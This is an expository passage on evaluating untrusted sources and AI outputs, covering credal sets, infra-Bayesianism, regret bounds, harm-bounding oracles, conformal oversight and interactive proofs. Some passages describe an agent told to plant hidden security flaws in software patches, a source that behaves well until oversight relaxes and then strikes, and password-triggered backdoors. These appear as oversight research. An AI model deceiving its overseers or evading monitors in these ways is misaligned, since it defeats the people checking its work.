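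Suppose the inspector's threshold is 1%. Her usual prior is split evenly between a careful and a careless kitchen, and gives five positive tests a probability of 0.00016. That is below the threshold, so she considers her only alternative, a prior on which the strips are contaminated. Even if she initially gave this alternative only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, it is now about six times as probable as her usual prior, so she switches.

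The result depends on how she divides the evidence. If she applies the rule after each dish, the first positive test has a probability of about 10% and each later one about 20%. None is below 1%, so she never reconsiders. An evaluator that uses a threshold should therefore apply it to a running total, such as the bettor's wealth in the tests described earlier, instead of to single observations.

According to Ortoleva, the rule also covers events with a prior probability of zero, for which Bayes' rule gives no answer. To allow this, Ortoleva gives up *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that an agent should later carry out the plans it made earlier, and replaces it with a different axiom. Departing from Bayes' rule is not in itself a flaw when every hypothesis is false. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some non-Bayesian updating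 can then outperform Bayesian updating. A more serious limitation is that the list of alternative priors is another hypothesis class, so the inspector can switch to contamination only if it was already on the list.

### Ranges of probability

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that the evaluator uses in place of a single one, without assigning probabilities to its members. Suppose the source has been right on 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, and 60% of past questions were easy. Its overall accuracy is 85%. The evaluator can't tell whether the present question is easy or hard, and doesn't know whether questions still arrive in the old proportions. It can only say that p lies between 0.7 and 0.95.

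Acting is worth 0.75 if the probability is 0.95 and −0.5 if it is 0.7. The usual rule for credal sets, *maximin*, is to choose the option with the best worst case. Ignoring the output is worth 0 in every case, so under this rule the evaluator should ignore it, although it would act if it used the single estimate of 85%.

If the old proportions still hold, the evaluator loses 0.25 per question by being this cautious. Such caution makes more sense if someone else chooses the questions. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a predictor called Omega that can ask either of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A player may decline to bet, or may bet on an answer to win $1.10 or lose $1. Bob, a Bayesian, has a single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question. Whichever question he hears, he must think one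 of the answers is at least 50% likely, so he expects to gain at least five cents by betting on it. But Omega knows the answers and can predict his bets. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks him one he will get wrong. He loses about 48 cents per round on average.

Ingrid's credal set contains every distribution on which the two answers are fair coin tosses, and it leaves open how Omega chooses. For any bets she might plan, one of these distributions has Omega choosing the question that hurts her, so she declines. (If she could toss a coin that Omega could not predict, and answer accordingly, she could bet safely.)

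Another cautious rule is to minimise the largest amount by which the evaluator could fall short of the better option. It could fall short by 0.5 if it acts and by 0.75 if it ignores the output, so under this rule it should act. The decision therefore depends on the rule as well as the range. Maximin suits an evaluator that needs a guaranteed minimum, while this rule suits one for which missed opportunities also matter.

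### Hypotheses about part of the world

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, uses credal sets as hypotheses. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits. An evaluator suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian still has to make some prediction about the odd bits, such as that they are fair coin tosses. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0, so the odd bits can follow any pattern, including one that no program could compute.

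Kosoy says that Bayesians are in effect certain that the world has low computational complexity, because all their hypotheses do. Assigning a probability to each distribution in the set wouldn't help, because averaging the distributions would produce a single one again, with definite predictions about the odd bits. If the evaluator leaves the set as it is, it can avoid making predictions about a process it can't compute.

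The evaluator can have many such hypotheses and give each one a prior probability P(h). It then chooses the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ P(h) × min E(utility of π)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses, and the minimum is the lowest expected utility on any distribution in h. The evaluator is therefore an ordinary Bayesian about which description holds, and assumes the worst about whatever that description leaves open.

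The learning guarantee assumes that the true process belongs to one of the evaluator's sets and that the hypotheses form a *learnable* class, which excludes problems where an early mistake can never be undone. Under these assumptions, the evaluator does at least as well in the long run as the worst-case guarantee it could have had if it had known from the start which set was right. For example, if the even bits really are 0, it learns to bet on them whatever the odd bits do. Assuming that some partial description is correct is weaker than assuming that some hypothesis is completely true, but if all the partial descriptions are false, the guarantee doesn't apply.

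Vague descriptions also give weak guarantees. An evaluator that assumes a coin has one unknown bias can learn the bias and profit from it. If it assumes only that each toss might have a different bias, it can't use past tosses to predict future ones, and it is guaranteed no more than it would get by declining every bet.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. Kosoy points out that this can make an evaluator abandon a plan that was best at the start. For example, suppose an evaluator is about to give a source a difficult exam. It holds two distributions, one for an expert, who would pass with a probability of 50%, and one for a fraud, who would pass with a probability of 1%. A source that fails has to pay the evaluator 2. If the source passes, the evaluator can act on its advice, which gains 1 from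 an expert and loses 4 from a fraud, or ignore it for a payoff of 0. Before the exam, the plans have these expected payoffs:

| Plan if the source passes | Expert | Fraud | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the advice | 1.5 | 1.94 | 1.5 |
| Ignore the advice | 1 | 1.98 | 1 |

Acting has the better worst case, so the evaluator plans to act. The source then passes. If the evaluator applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, acting is worth 1 under the expert distribution and −4 under the fraud distribution, so it decides to ignore the advice. This gives the fraud distribution as much weight as the expert one, even though the result was 50 times less likely under it.

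The infra-Bayesian update keeps two extra numbers for each distribution: the probability of what happened under that distribution, and the part of the expected payoff that comes from outcomes that didn't happen. After the pass, acting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5 under the expert distribution and 0.01 × (−4) + 1.98 = 1.94 under the fraud distribution. These values are the same as before the exam, so the evaluator keeps its plan.

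The decision still depends on a penalty that the source will now never incur. An evaluator that always reconsiders and ignores such penalties can count on a payoff of only 1 at the start, instead of 1.5. An evaluator that cares only about its future payoffs could still reasonably object to counting the penalty.

### Does worst-case reasoning lead to paralysis?

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis on which every action has the same worst case doesn't affect the decision, because it adds the same amount to the value of each option. If the evaluator gives 5% probability to a hypothesis on which a meteor might kill it whatever it does, its choice depends on the other 95%. This addresses the obvious objection that the worst case is nearly always terrible, since anyone might have a stroke or be hit by a meteor in the next minute, and a person who planned for nothing else would never do anything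 useful.

This reply fails when the evaluator has a safe option. Suppose the evaluator gives 95% to the hypothesis that the source is right 85% of the time, and 5% to a catch-all hypothesis that anything might happen. Acting on the output is worth 0.25 under the first hypothesis and −4 in the worst case under the catch-all, while ignoring the output is worth 0. Acting is then worth 0.95 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 4, or about 0.04, so the evaluator acts. If the catch-all had 6% instead, the evaluator would ignore the output. The rule resolves the earlier uncertainty about the catch-all by using its worst case, and a small change in a prior that nobody knows how to set can reverse the decision.

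The rule can also favour action. Suppose the evaluator loses 1 by ignoring a right output, as it might with a correct diagnosis. If p lies between 0.7 and 0.95, ignoring the output is worth −0.95 in the worst case and acting is worth −0.5, so the evaluator should act. When decisions repeat and single losses are small, an evaluator can also place occasional bets to find out whether the source is predictable, and stop if it keeps losing. The objection that the rule causes paralysis is strongest for large, irreversible decisions, where such experiments are impossible, but caution is also easiest to defend in those cases.

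### Competing with a list of experts

An evaluator can also give up on having a true hypothesis and compare itself with a list of *experts*. These may be people, programs or simple rules, and nothing requires any of them to be right. *Regret* is the evaluator's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. A standard method for keeping it low is *Hedge*, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s:

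1. Start with equal weights on all N experts.
2. In each round, follow one expert, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight.
3. When the losses are known, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate, and repeat.

If each loss is between 0 and 1, and η is set suitably for the number of rounds T, then for every sequence of losses

expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

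With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 34. If the best expert makes 100 mistakes, the evaluator should expect to make no more than about 134. A million experts would raise the bound only to about 83, because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at 1. If the best expert's total loss is L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*)/N, so the final ln W is at least −ηL* − ln N. In each round, ln W changes by at most −η times the evaluator's expected loss, plus η²/8. Combining these facts over T rounds shows that regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes this expression and gives the bound. The argument assumes nothing about where the losses come from.

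Step 3 resembles Bayes' rule, and is identical to it when η is 1 and loss is minus the log of the probability that an expert gave to the outcome. In the example with 10 experts, η is about 0.14, so Hedge learns slowly, much like the repair for misspecified regression described earlier.

The evaluator in the running example could use two experts, "always act" and "always ignore". Its payoffs have a range of 5 instead of 1, so the bound for 1,000 rounds is about 93. If the source is right 85% of the time, always acting earns 250, and Hedge earns at least 157 on average. If the source is right 70% of the time, always acting loses 500, while Hedge loses at most about 93. Maximin over the range would earn 0 in both cases. But to use Hedge, the evaluator has to find out after each round whether the output was right, even when it ignored the output.

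Low regret may still be of little use if all the experts are poor. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism* describes a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After ten runs, or 1,023 tosses, "always tails" has been wrong 341 times and "always heads" 682 times. With these two experts, Hedge is guaranteed only to make at most about 360 mistakes. The rule "repeat the last outcome", which was not one of the experts, would have made about ten.

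The comparison can also mislead when the source reacts to the evaluator, because regret is calculated with the source's actual moves held fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, defecting pays more than cooperating in every round if the opponent's moves are fixed, so an evaluator with low regret will learn to defect nearly always. It would have earned more by cooperating, because tit-for-tat would then have cooperated too.

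### Abstaining and asking

Hedge limits total losses, which doesn't help much if a single mistake is unacceptable. An evaluator that can abstain may do better. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues studied a classifier that learns from labelled examples and then either labels each test input or answers "don't know". An adversary may have chosen the test inputs.

Suppose the evaluator knows that the right label is "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it. In training, every input up to 0.40 had the label "no" and every input from 0.42 had the label "yes". Every threshold that fits these data gives 0.3 the label "no" and 0.9 the label "yes", but some give 0.41 the label "no" and others "yes". The evaluator should therefore abstain on inputs between 0.40 and 0.42. An adversary that sends only such inputs can make it abstain every time, but can't make it give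 a wrong label.

For larger classes, Goldwasser and colleagues' method fits one classifier, then searches for others that agree with it on the training inputs but disagree on many of the test inputs. It abstains wherever they disagree. They prove that the classifier makes few errors on the test inputs and would rarely abstain on inputs like those in training. Both rates fall roughly as √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d measures the complexity of the class. The main result holds for any test inputs, but only if some rule in the class gives the right labels. If the correct label is "no" again above 0.8 and no training example came from that region, every threshold the evaluator considers will give the same wrong label there, so it won't abstain.

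An evaluator that has to act can ask for help instead of abstaining. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an idealised agent that keeps a set of its most probable world models and chooses the action with the best worst case across that set. It can hand over any decision to a mentor, such as a human whose behaviour is known to be safe. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. With enough pessimism, it also has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before. These results again assume that the agent's class contains the true world model.

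### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea to decide which of an AI system's actions to block. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. Even if nobody knows which, the committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the true theory's estimate. The committee can dismiss the least plausible theories, since some fit the evidence better than others.

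The method ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. It blocks an action if any remaining theory gives it too high a probability of harm. Suppose the true theory has prior probability P. By the same reasoning as in Ville's inequality, its posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ × P. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dismissed, so the highest remaining estimate of harm is never below the true probability.

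The guarantee can require extreme caution. If the true theory is one of 1,024 equally probable ones and δ is 5%, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000, so even very improbable theories can block an action. Experiments used a simple game with 1,024 possible reward rules, in which too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. A low α prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action. With a high α, explosions were frequent and the risk estimates for dangerous actions were usually too low.

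Bengio and colleagues state that the bounds depend on giving the true theory a positive prior. They note that, when observations are independent, their convergence result can be adapted to a class that lacks the true theory by using the closest theories instead. But the closest theory can badly underestimate harm, as it did for the source that errs only when it profits from a wrong answer.

An unsigned commentary, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the bound is circular for systems that work in the open world. Checking that the class contains a correct theory of harm would amount to checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which was the original safety problem. The objection seems right for open-ended tasks but not for narrow ones. In the game, the designers knew the class contained the true theory because they had written the rules. Bengio and colleagues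 suggest that bounds based on partial explanations might remove the need for one complete and correct theory. That would bring their approach closer to infra-Bayesianism.

### Adjusting caution after each loss

*Conformal* methods avoid the need for a true theory by adjusting to observed mistakes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply one to a strong AI agent that several weaker overseers supervise. The agent proposes actions and gives each a score for usefulness. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The method subtracts a penalty from each score, equal to a caution level λ times the total difference between the overseers' ratings of that action and their ratings of the fallback. It chooses the action with the highest result. After each round it updates the caution level:

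λ_new = λ + η × (loss − α)

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the target loss rate, and η is again a step size. Caution rises after a harmful action and falls slowly after harmless ones.

Adding up these changes gives the guarantee. After T rounds, λ has changed by η times the difference between the total loss and αT. But λ can't rise much above the level at which the method always chooses the fallback, because the fallback causes no loss. The total loss therefore can't exceed αT by more than a fixed amount. With λ starting at 0, η at 0.3 and that level at 3, the excess is at most 11, however many rounds the method runs. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations and doesn't require a true model of the agent, but it does require the overseers to rate every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback.

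Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. The agent wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. With the target rate for choosing a patch with a hidden flaw set at 5%, the method chose one in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the minimal patch, the safe fallback, solved 12.0%. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0%, but 55% of those patches contained a planted flaw. Meeting the target therefore meant giving up most of the benefit of the more thorough patches.

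In the experiment, the researchers had planted the flaws, so the method received feedback after each choice on whether the patch contained one. An evaluator that can't recognise a flaw has no loss to enter into the update. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the observed losses add only a small term that shrinks with time, and that limited delays also do little damage. An undiscovered flaw is a different kind of error, because the method counts it as a success and becomes less cautious. The guarantee also doesn't limit when the permitted losses occur. A source could behave well long enough for λ to fall, then cause harm when the stakes were highest. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, for which they recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

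## Checking an answer without predicting the source

Overman and Bayati's method needs someone to find out, after each choice, whether the patch contained a flaw. Sometimes the evaluator can check the answer directly, as with the factors of 8,051, and needs no record of past answers. A forced win in Hex is harder to confirm because nobody knows a short certificate for one. But an evaluator that can question the source and make random choices can check many claims of this kind.

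Suppose a source tells a colour-blind evaluator that two balls, alike in every other way, have different colours. She holds one in each hand, puts her hands behind her back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows the balls again and asks the source whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, a source with normal sight is always right. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers, she can be confident that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

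### What an interactive proof guarantees

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff turned this kind of test into a general theory in the 1980s. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true. The verifier can toss coins but has to finish in polynomial time. After exchanging messages with the prover, it accepts or rejects the claim. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two conditions for such a protocol:

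- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

The exact numbers don't matter. A verifier that runs the protocol 101 times and follows the majority brings either error down to about 0.03%.

Soundness holds against every possible prover, including dishonest ones with unlimited computing power, so the verifier needs no hypothesis about the source. Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm, by contrast, holds only if the evaluator's class contains the true theory. The probability in a soundness guarantee comes from the verifier's own coin tosses, whose distribution is known. Putnam's construction, in which a source computes the evaluator's prediction and then does something else, also fails here, because a prover can't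 compute the result of a future coin toss even if it has the verifier's entire program.

Completeness does depend on the source, because the verifier may reject a true claim that the source was unable or unwilling to prove.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a sum that has far too many terms to add up directly. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* credits it to a 1990 paper by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

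A small example has only four terms. Let g(x, y) = xy + x, with all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 3 over the four inputs in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the claim is true. The verifier can check it without adding them:

1. The prover adds up g over both values of y, leaves x open, and sends the resulting polynomial, 3X.
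2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 0 + 3 = 3, which matches the claim.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and sends it. Since 3X is 15 when X is 5, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15.
4. The prover fixes x at 5, leaves y open, and sends 5Y + 5.
5. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 10 = 15, as required. It picks another random number, say 7, at which 5Y + 5 is 40.
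6. The verifier calculates g(5, 7) = 35 + 5 = 40 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It can't send 3X, because 0 + 3 is not 4. It has to send a different line, such as 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 4. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 1. If the verifier picks 1, the prover can answer truthfully from then on and the verifier will accept the false claim. Any other number leaves the prover with a new false claim to defend. At 5, for example, 2X + 1 is 11, but g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 15. The prover then has to send a second false line, which again agrees with the correct one in at most one point, and this time the verifier calculates the correct value itself. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about 2%.

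For a polynomial with m variables, each with an exponent of at most d, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the chance of accepting a false sum is at most

m × d / p

With 100 variables, exponents of at most 1 and a 128-bit prime, the sum has about 10^30 terms. The verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of g, and its chance of error is less than 1 in 10^36.

The verifier has to keep each random number secret until the prover has sent its polynomial. A prover that knew the 5 in advance could choose a false line that had the correct value at 5. The verifier also can't skip the final calculation. MIT gives an example in which a cheating prover passes the check in every round and fails only at the end.

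Logical questions become sums of this kind if "not x" is written as 1 − x and "and" as multiplication. "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y), which is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Its sum over all inputs is the number of inputs that make the statement true. Adi Shamir extended the method to statements that alternate between "there is" and "for every". The claim that a player has a forced win in Hex has this form, because it means there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on until the player wins. A source with enough computing power can therefore convince a much weaker evaluator that a forced win exists.

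### How far one prover can go

Shamir proved in 1990 that a problem has an interactive proof exactly when it is in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE). One direction is fairly easy, because a machine with a polynomial amount of memory can find the prover's best strategy by going through all possible conversations one at a time, so it can decide any problem that has an interactive proof. The other direction, that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, uses sum-check.

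A verifier can check more claims, including some whose certificates are exponentially long, if it questions several provers separately. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but the guarantee fails if they can communicate during the questioning.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. The refutation does not affect Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, which does not assume that any problem is hard. If every problem in PSPACE had a fast algorithm, the theorem would still be true, but a verifier would no longer need a prover.

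Real sources have limits too, and the prover in Shamir's protocol may need exponentially more time than computing the answer would take. A *doubly efficient* proof avoids this. In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found one for computations with a small number of layers, each containing many steps that could run at the same time. The prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation, and the verifier does little more than read the input.

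### Trusting a source without sharing a language

In these protocols the verifier understands the prover but doesn't trust it. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) studies the opposite case. Bob has limited computing power and wants the answer to a yes-or-no question. Alice is an extraterrestrial who can answer any question and is willing to help, but she and Bob share no language. If they did, he could solve any problem by asking her, including problems that no computer can solve. Without a shared language, he can solve only the problems in PSPACE, the same ones a verifier can solve with a prover it understands but doesn't trust.

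In their definition, Alice is *helpful* if some efficient user could get the right answers from her, whatever messages she had received before. This excludes an Alice who tosses a secret coin before each answer and reverses the answer if the coin lands heads. Someone who knew the tosses could decode her answers, but Bob has no way to learn how the coin landed.

Bob lists every program that could serve as an interpreter between his questions and Alice's messages. He guesses an interpreter and an answer, then runs an interactive proof of that answer with the interpreted Alice as the prover. If the proof succeeds, he accepts the answer. Otherwise he tries another guess. He gives each interpreter a limited time and comes back to it later with more, so a program that never finishes can't stop the search. A wrong interpreter only turns Alice into a bad prover, which the proof's soundness protects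 him against. If Alice is helpful, he will eventually reach an interpreter that works.

This search can take a very long time. Suppose Alice ignores any message that doesn't begin with a certain 40-bit password. She is still helpful, because a user who knew the password could learn a lot from her, but Bob may need a trillion attempts to find it. Juba and Sudan use such passwords to prove that Bob's running time must grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter, unless randomised algorithms can solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time.

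A diagonal argument shows that Bob can't solve problems outside PSPACE, even though Alice wants to help. Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication*, gives a simple version of one step. Suppose Alice's replies end the conversation as quickly as possible. A machine with polynomial memory can work out those replies and simulate the whole conversation, including Bob's verdict. If the verdict were always right, the problem would be in PSPACE. For any problem outside PSPACE, some Alice must therefore mislead Bob about at least one question.

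That Alice might not be helpful to anyone, so Juba and Sudan build a new one from her. Let k be the length of the longest message Bob sends her about that question. The new Alice gives the misleading replies to all messages of up to k symbols. If a message starts with k + 1 zeros, she ignores the zeros and replies as a helpful Alice would. She is helpful to any user who knows about the zeros, but Bob never sends a message that long, so she misleads him too.

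The theorem makes the extreme assumption that Alice's language could be any efficient recoding of any other. People and AI models trained on human writing share much of their language. But the argument still matters for any part of an explanation that the evaluator can't interpret. Even if a stronger source is completely honest, the evaluator has to test its own interpretation of that part, and it can use only interpretations it can test. Some misunderstandings never show up. If Alice and Bob have opposite meanings for "left" and "right", and for every related pair of words, their conversation may make perfect sense to both of them.

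### Sensing progress

Sudan mentions the objection that nobody communicates in order to solve PSPACE problems. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extend the theory to other goals, such as printing a page on an unfamiliar printer. The user can try one file format after another, as long as it can tell when the page has come out right. They call this ability *sensing*. Sensing is *safe* if a user that is making no progress eventually gets a negative signal. It is *viable* if, with at least one server, the user gets only positive signals.

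A user can provably achieve its goal with any server in a class if, for each server, there is a strategy that succeeds with safe sensing and positive signals throughout. The user tries strategies in turn and drops each one when it senses a lack of progress. The server doesn't have to be more intelligent than the user. A printer, for example, is useful because it can put ink on paper. Juba and Sudan (2008) state the general principle in *Universal Semantic Communication II* that a user can achieve a goal without a common language if and only if it can verify some related goal that is sufficient for the first.

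Goldreich and colleagues show that no method can greatly reduce the number of attempts in general. They recommend trying the most likely interpretations first, so that the user needs few attempts if their initial guess is right. But each wrong guess can do damage before the user drops it, so this approach suits printers better than medicines. A goal may also depend on things the user can't sense, like the slow refrigerant leak in the air conditioner example.

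### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an evaluator can detect success very reliably. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The check involves no interaction or randomness, and it works the same way whoever wrote the proof.

In 2026 such checks covered several major results by AI systems. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof. The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that a Lean version was ready the day after the models found the proof. A mathematician can accept these theorems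 without knowing how the models found the proofs or what they will prove next.

The evaluator still has to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a proof assistant can check a formal theorem exactly even if the theorem doesn't match the informal claim. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgot this could state and prove a different theorem from the one they had in mind. A theorem may also be vacuously true. Any claim about all numbers that are both even and odd is provable, because there are no such numbers.

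The evaluator therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. An evaluator that doesn't trust the source should write the statement itself. Independent work on the same theorem also helps. Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, and obtained a Lean certificate. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

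Getting the statement right is harder for software, because there is often no agreed definition of what a program should do. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project in which its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't cover longer inputs or programs with several threads, and it doesn't show that the programs give the right results.

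### Certifying one answer or the whole source

A proof that one answer is right doesn't show that the next one will be, so an evaluator might prefer to certify the source once and then rely on everything it produces. Rice's theorem (1953) is an obstacle to this. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to AI safety.

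For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and gives a wrong answer if M ever finishes. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could always recognise safe programs could therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can guarantee that a truly general AI will remain safe as it modifies itself, but accepts that certifying a fixed system at one moment may be possible. Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, and it doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as its length. People can still prove things about particular programs, as the work on software libraries shows. A designer can also choose a program that makes the proof easier, or require a new proof before each modification.

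Testing has a different limitation. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, consider an evaluator that can see only a program's inputs and outputs and wants to know how many of the 2^n possible inputs make it fail. They prove that no method with T tests can reliably estimate this number to within M if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2)

With 64-bit inputs and a margin of one million, even two trillion tests are not enough.

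The proof compares a program that never fails with one that fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. The tests will probably all miss the block, in which case the evaluator can't distinguish the programs, and any estimate it gives is off by more than M for one of them. Considering only simple programs doesn't help, because a program needs only two comparisons to tell whether an input is in the block. The argument can hold even when the number of tests exceeds the length of the program's full description.

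Wu and colleagues note that random sampling can estimate a program's average failure rate without any assumptions about the program. If inputs arrive at random, a block of two million failures among all 64-bit inputs hardly matters, since it affects about one input in nine trillion. It does matter if someone chooses the inputs, or if one failure would be a disaster.

Some kinds of program can't have errors that are this hard to detect. A *parity function* reports whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the evaluator knows that the program computes some parity function, 20 random tests will almost certainly show whether it is the right one. Sum-check works for a similar reason. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so even if only one of 10^30 terms is wrong,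 a random check will almost certainly show that the sum is false.

An evaluator that checks each answer as it arrives doesn't need to find hidden failures in advance. Even if a program misbehaves only when it receives a secret password, the wrong answer will fail its check. But the evaluator has to run a new check for every answer, and a check covers only what the claim states.

### When a person carries out the checks

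Zhang and colleagues adapt interactive proofs, which assume a verifier who makes no mistakes, to a human verifier who can make them. In their example, a conference organiser checks an AI model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. She lists all J requirements, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. In each round, she draws one requirement at random and checks it by comparing the schedule with the records. If any requirement fails, she has at least a 1/J chance of drawing a failed one in each round, whatever the model outputs.

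Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim can pass a check that she carries out correctly, and c the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. Each passed check multiplies her evidence by 1/r, where

r = 1 − c × (1 − q)

The evaluator rejects the claim if a check fails and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its replies to everything that has happened so far.

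With 20 requirements, perfect checking and δ at 5%, she needs 59 random checks, although going through the whole list would take only 20. If she makes a mistake in 10% of checks, she needs 66. The chance that she does all 66 correctly is only about 0.1%, so the method can't guarantee more than about a 0.1% chance of accepting a schedule with no conflicts. Extra checks make her less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

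Random checks work better if a false claim is likely to fail each of them. To check a claimed product of two n-by-n matrices, for example, the verifier can multiply both sides by a random list of 0s and 1s. This takes about n² steps, while the school method takes about n³. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so five checks leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, on their assumptions about mental effort, a person could meet their targets for both kinds of error with five such checks, but not by spending the same total effort on multiplying the matrices.

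### Computations that consult human judgement

Many tasks depend on judgements that no program can replace. For example, whether a long contract is acceptable depends on what a lawyer would think of each passage. Theorists model such a task as a computation that consults an *oracle*, a component that answers questions without revealing how. Standard interactive proofs don't work here because sum-check needs a polynomial that the verifier can calculate at points such as (5, 7), and there is no such polynomial for a lawyer's opinion.

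Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, construct protocols for some of these tasks that need only one prover. (Debate, which adds a second source to argue against the first, is the usual approach.) They call a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. One of their protocols works like this:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle, with its answer.
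2. It sends the verifier a short code, calculated from the entire record, that commits it to every entry.
3. It proves, with a short cryptographic proof, that the computation reaches the claimed result if the recorded answers are right.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the prover to reveal them. It puts the same questions to the real oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

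If more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong, the sample misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. If fewer are wrong, they don't affect the result. When ε is 1%, the verifier needs only 200 human judgements, even if the full computation uses a million. Repeating the protocol reduces the chance of error.

This soundness guarantee does assume that the source can't break the cryptography. A prover that could find two records with the same code could change its answers after seeing which entries the verifier had picked. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but these take more rounds and more work for the verifier.

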